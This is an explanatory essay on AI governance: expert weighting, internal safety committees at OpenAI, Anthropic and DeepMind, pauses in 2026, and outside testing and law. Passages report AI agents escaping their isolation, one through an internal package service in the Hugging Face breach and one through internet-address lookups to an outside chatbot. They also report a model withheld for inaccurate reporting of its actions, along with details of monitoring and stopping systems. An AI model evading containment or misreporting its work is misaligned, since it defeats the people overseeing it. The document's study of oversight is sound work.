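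Suppose two experts answer 20 test questions. A perfectly calibrated expert would expect the true answers to fall into the four ranges 1, 9, 9 and 1 times. Expert A's fall 1, 8, 10 and 1 times, and expert B's fall 4, 6, 5 and 5 times. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It is about 0.97 for A and 0.0009 for B. B's score is low because nine answers fall in the lowest and highest ranges, instead of the expected two.

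An expert's weight is this score multiplied by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, so that nobody can get a high weight by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight, though their answers still appear in the record. With a cutoff of 0.05, B would have no influence on the final estimate. In 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, about seven in ten of the 320 experts also scored below 0.05.

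A fair test of weighting has to use questions that played no part in setting the weights, because experts chosen for doing well on a set of questions will naturally score well on those questions. Abigail Colson and Cooke ran such a test in 2017 with the same 33 studies, using 80% of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. The weighted combination did better than a simple average of all the experts in 26 studies. If there were no real difference between the methods, a result that good would occur about once in 1,000 times. In an earlier check by Robert Clemen, weighting did better in only nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Overall, the evidence favours weighting, but the advantage is smaller on new questions than on the ones used to set the weights.

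For an AI committee, the hard part would be finding suitable test questions. Volcanologists can be tested on past eruptions, and their skill probably carries over to the next one. There are no past AI catastrophes, so the organisers would have to choose questions about something else, and their choice could decide the result. Using all 38 questions from the tournament would give experts and superforecasters roughly equal weight, while using only the four on AI progress in the table would give the experts more and raise the combined estimate of extinction risk. Yet accuracy on such questions had no clear connection with people's estimates of existential risk, so the committee could not learn from either set whose estimate was closer to the truth.

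Weighting members by their accuracy would be more useful for the smaller claims in a safety case. Before a developer reveals its results, the organisers could ask members to predict how often a model recognised that it was being tested, or what share of planted attacks its monitoring software caught. The answers would arrive within days, and a member who was repeatedly surprised by them should have less say in judging whether the monitoring is good enough. The organisers would need new questions for each generation of models, since someone who predicted the last one well may be wrong about the next.

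## Committees at AI developers and testers, and what became of their verdicts

Even a committee that judges every system correctly protects nobody if the developer ignores its verdicts. At the leading AI companies, internal committees mostly advise the executives who make the decisions. The companies publish so little about these committees that it is hard to find a case where one rejected a frontier model and was not overruled.

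### From a test result to a decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports on a model's abilities and safeguards. Under the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the group can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards too weak and propose other conditions. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk of severe harm.

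OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's chair and members for one-year terms, so it could remove a persistent critic by not renewing the appointment. As a modest check, any employee can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information, so executives who overrule the group risk their staff finding out.

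OpenAI's board can reverse these decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review them and demand reports. But OpenAI's leaders have no stated duty to tell the committee each time they overrule the advisory group, so the committee may learn of it only if it knows what to ask for.

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs that committee. The Tribune's *AI's humanity takeover?* describes it as a panel of four that can halt the release of a system it finds unsafe. When California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to adopt a new corporate structure in October 2025, they made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements. OpenAI could hardly abolish the committee without a dispute with both states. Kolter sits on the non-profit's board and can attend the for-profit's board meetings as an observer. He would not tell the Associated Press whether the committee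 had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force during 2025, staff wrote reports much like OpenAI's, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. They informed the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders without shares in the company who elect some of its directors. The officer was Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic cofounder, so both decision-makers had a large stake in the company.

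That procedure led to at least one cautious decision. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its predecessors had, because it could not rule out that the model would give substantial help to someone making weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic did not wait for proof that the safeguards were necessary.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case for a model that reaches certain dangerous abilities. Google can release the model only after an internal governance body finds the safety case adequate. This gives the body more power than OpenAI's advisory group has, at least on paper. An earlier version named three councils that might fill this role, including an AGI Safety Council led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. Google has not made clear which of them makes the final decision.

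| Developer | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board, including its Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Staff and outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board of directors |
| Google DeepMind (2025 framework) | Safety staff | An internal governance body | Not public |

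In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published rules of 12 developers against 65 criteria taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The governance criteria cover go/no-go decisions, advice, audit and board oversight. The median company scored 20% on governance, and it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Many companies promised only that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development.

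The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was 0%, although Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit. Yet a company that copied the best governance practice from each of its peers would have scored 75%, so better solutions were already known. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. A company with weak commitments could still have a careful chief executive, but outsiders would have no way to hold that person's successor to the same standard.

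### Who approves a dangerous test?

Testing an AI model can do damage before anyone reaches a verdict on the finished model. ARC Evals, which renamed itself METR in late 2023, warned in *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee* that its experiments could cause harm without proper supervision, and that publishing its methods in full could help others build dangerous models. It therefore appointed a committee to advise on the decisions with the greatest potential for catastrophe.

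The committee has no legal power over the organisation, but its members may criticise it publicly. Public criticism is a real sanction because developers and governments rely on a tester's reputation for care, but it works only if the members hear about an experiment in time. Whether they have ever objected to one is not public.

METR's standard for its own work is also partly relative. It committed to imposing risks only when they were small compared with those that AI developers impose, and when the benefits were in proportion to the risks. If developers became more reckless, the first condition would be easier to meet.

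The breach of Hugging Face during a test at OpenAI in July 2026 shows why tests need approval too, since a committee that waited for the test results would have received them after the break-in. 日本時事新聞 reports that the breach was mainly caused by a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. The model's agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged messages through an internal service for downloading software components and reached the internet through the same service.

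### Verdicts that companies bypassed

Axon's ethics board did give its verdict in advance. In the spring of 2022 it voted by two to one against even a limited trial of drones armed with tasers. Weeks later, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, killed 19 children and two teachers, the company announced a plan to put drones in schools, and nine board members resigned over it. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, paused the project amid public criticism. The resignations seem to have achieved more than the vote, but members can resign only once.

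Microsoft and OpenAI had a committee with a stronger mandate, the joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review major new models before either company released them. In late 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had done so without the board's approval, and that some employees believed the new Bing contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. He also said the board did nothing to prevent a wider release once it learned of the tests. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but later acknowledged that some had used an early version and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

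According to *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the company's independent directors learned about India by accident, when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

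The joint board could not refuse a release that nobody had submitted to it. It seems to have had no independent way to find out what either company was running, and there is no public sign that anyone was penalized for bypassing it. A committee with access to the developer's deployment records could have noticed the Indian tests itself. Better still, engineers could make the release system block any new model that lacks the committee's electronic signature.

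### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors had far more formal power than any safety committee. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Altman, explaining only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many also had money at stake, because the company was arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. On 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement to bring Altman back. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat on the board.

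The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and concluded in 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, so it was not a verdict on a model. Staff who defended a popular chief executive might have reacted differently to a finding that a system was dangerous. Still, the directors had a clear legal right to make their decision but could not make it last, because almost everyone whose cooperation they needed rejected it.

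The directors in 2023 weakened their own position by giving employees so little evidence. A safety committee that halted a release would have a better chance of making the halt hold if it published its reasons, since engineers could then check them and some might take its side. Kolter's committee is also backed by agreements with California and Delaware, which the 2023 directors didn't have. Those agreements would help against an executive who wanted to ignore a halt, but neither state can stop researchers from leaving.

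### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their own work for safety reasons. The table lists the year's main decisions to pause or withhold a model, and Anthropic's earlier decision to drop its promise to pause.

| Decision | Who made it, as far as is public | A committee's part |
|---|---|---|
| February: Anthropic drops its unilateral commitments to pause | Executives and the board of directors | Policy changes needed the board's approval |
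| August: OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training | OpenAI, without naming anyone | Not public |
| 20 September to 1 October: OpenAI stops training and testing its most capable models | OpenAI, without naming anyone | Not public |
| September: OpenAI withholds a model that missed its safety standard | OpenAI, without naming anyone | Not public |
| September: the UK AI Security Institute does not receive some new models | Anthropic, then both companies at the reported request of the White House | None known |
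| 30 November: Anthropic announces a delay in training its next model | Chief executive Dario Amodei announced it | Not public |

The August pause is the best evidence that an internal procedure can make a difference. OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could no longer rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a coming model. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that threshold while it worked out further safeguards.

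OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run of such training remained on hold. OpenAI gave both the Astra results and the Hugging Face breach as reasons, so the written threshold may not have been decisive. But the threshold was in place before anyone knew which model would reach it or how much a delay would cost, and executives who wanted to carry on would have had to break a public promise.

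The delay to Astra was short. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and announced stronger safeguards for release, and Astra came out within days. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group should have assessed those safeguards before leadership accepted the remaining risk. OpenAI has not published the group's verdict, so outsiders cannot tell whether the group endorsed the release or opposed it and was overruled.

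It is also unclear how secure the group's evidence is. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company had divided its Preparedness team's work among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that research leaders for each danger all report to its head of safety. Either way, the executives who receive the group's advice also control the people who produce its evidence.

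The September pause began with an alarm on 20 September, when an agent in training got around its isolation by sending questions to an outside chatbot through the system that looks up internet addresses. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later. Stopping the work then took two and a half hours. A month earlier, OpenAI had told its teams to pause any activity that triggered the most serious kind of alarm if they could not dismiss the alarm within 30 minutes. If this alarm was of that kind, the staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

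OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, even if the researchers' own programs have no stop function. A committee with such a control, and the authority to use it, would no longer depend on the researchers to halt a training run.

In late September OpenAI also held back a model that had not met the company's standards for staying within its instructions and accurately reporting its actions. Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision, but told the Science Media Centre that outsiders needed a way to learn how OpenAI had made it. A company that voluntarily withholds one model might apply a lower standard to the next without outsiders knowing.

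OpenAI's guidelines on safety documentation for training, and its new reviews between stages, let a committee act much earlier than a single review before release would. According to 日本時事新聞, the company is prepared to stop training or hold back a release if the evidence is insufficient. The board's committee oversees the process, and the advisory group may examine the decision at each stage. The weakness is that the group's examination is optional, so leadership could move a model into internal use based on a review the group never saw.

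The advisory group does have the final say when staff disagree about whether OpenAI should publish an incident. Any employee can propose publishing one.

### Anthropic's promise and its pause

Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not make its safeguards strong enough for its models, but in February 2026 it replaced this promise with a weaker one. TIME reported that Anthropic would now delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Kaplan told the magazine that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models if competitors carried on.

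This is the argument about rivals again, and it may be right. But the new policy also changed what a committee could achieve inside the company. Under the old policy, the company should have paused if its safeguards were found inadequate. Now its leaders would also have to agree that it was ahead of its competitors, which safety tests can't measure.

Nine months later Anthropic slowed down anyway. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei announced a training delay of at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said no specific incident had caused it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, likewise describes a delay to pre-training, the first and longest phase of training, until at least January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI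 models to improve safety*, instead describes a pause on the general release of new advanced models.

The difference between those accounts matters because a pause on releases alone would leave the company free to train a stronger model and use it internally, where METR and others see much of the danger. A delay in training would also postpone that danger.

Some critics will see the announcement as public relations. It came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was then facing growing criticism from AI safety researchers who had once been its closest allies. A six-week delay is still a real setback for a company in a race, and it is more than the February policy clearly required. But Amodei can end the delay as freely as he began it. Anthropic has not published a test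 that the next model must pass before training starts, or named anyone who could extend the delay against his wishes.

### The case for leaving the decision to executives

Companies have serious reasons to let executives decide. Executives see losses and dangers that a safety committee may not, including what competitors are doing and what customers would lose. Committee members also have an incentive to be too cautious, because people will blame them if they approve a system that causes harm, but hardly anyone will notice the benefits lost if they refuse a safe one.

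Executives can also commit more resources and act faster. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. An advisory group could recommend this spending, but only management could order it. The rule that the group cannot "filibuster" also lets a chief executive halt a model without waiting for a meeting.

Amodei also argues that a general halt to AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted by Ortutay), because democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and because AI will bring great benefits. He believes that developers can make AI safe, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. An executive with this view will not want to give a veto to a committee that considers only the danger of one model.

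OpenAI's framework accounts for competition in a more limited way. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly, and it must remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them.

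Most of these arguments support letting executives stop a system, but give much less support to letting them approve one over a committee's objection. A company could require both its chief executive and its safety committee to agree before it runs a system, and let either of them halt it. An overcautious committee would block some good systems, but the chief executive could still halt a system in an emergency without waiting for the committee.

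The commercial cost of caution may also be smaller than executives fear. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay. One day's trading is weak evidence, and investors might react differently to a delay of a year. In the same essay, Amodei asked for limits that he could not lift himself: "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and a rule blocking the training or deployment of models above certain thresholds if safety had not kept pace.

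### Outsiders who can test, publish or enforce

Outside testers depend on the company for access unless a law guarantees it. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute. Two weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold these models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

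The institute had usually tested models before release, so a request from another government was enough to deprive it of its best opportunity to find a problem. It kept some access, and in December *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models could break into the institute's most difficult simulated company network. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three months earlier.

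OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement has rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing the results. These assessors could learn about a dangerous model before OpenAI uses it internally, which the British institute usually cannot. They have no power to stop that use, so their influence will depend on how freely and how soon they can publish.

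METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published their own investigations of the Hugging Face breach, so outsiders did not have to rely only on OpenAI's account. Publishing an objection before a model runs would be more valuable, because executives would then have to explain why they were going ahead.

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish safety rules and follow them, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times. OpenAI's published rules cover four categories of risk, including loss of control, and describe three tiers for every category except harmful manipulation. The Midas Project found that the company had released GPT-5.6 and Astra without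 publishing a tier for any category. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied.

Both sides can find support in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document in question. In it, OpenAI says it publishes details of its risk assessments when it launches a model. But it promises to use the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and describes most of the tiers for loss of control as exploratory. Such vague wording makes a violation harder to prove. Companies write their own rules under SB 53, so they may even benefit from promising less. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

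The maximum fine is also tiny next to the $81 billion Anthropic raised in its stock market debut, which would cover the maximum penalty for 81,000 violations. An order to withdraw a model would be much harder to ignore. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take its two most advanced models off the market for almost three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

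That was the clearest case of the year in which someone outside a company overruled its decision to release. But Ruberry notes that the administration has kept its review framework secret, so outsiders can't check whether an official objected to a model for good reasons. A secret review could stop a safe model for political reasons or pass a dangerous one, and it would be as hard to correct as the secret calculations at Los Alamos.

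The White House has since set dates for a more regular system. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary. An auditor could give a safety team's warnings more force by checking whether executives had acted on them, if the auditor could see the warnings and did not depend on those executives for the next contract.
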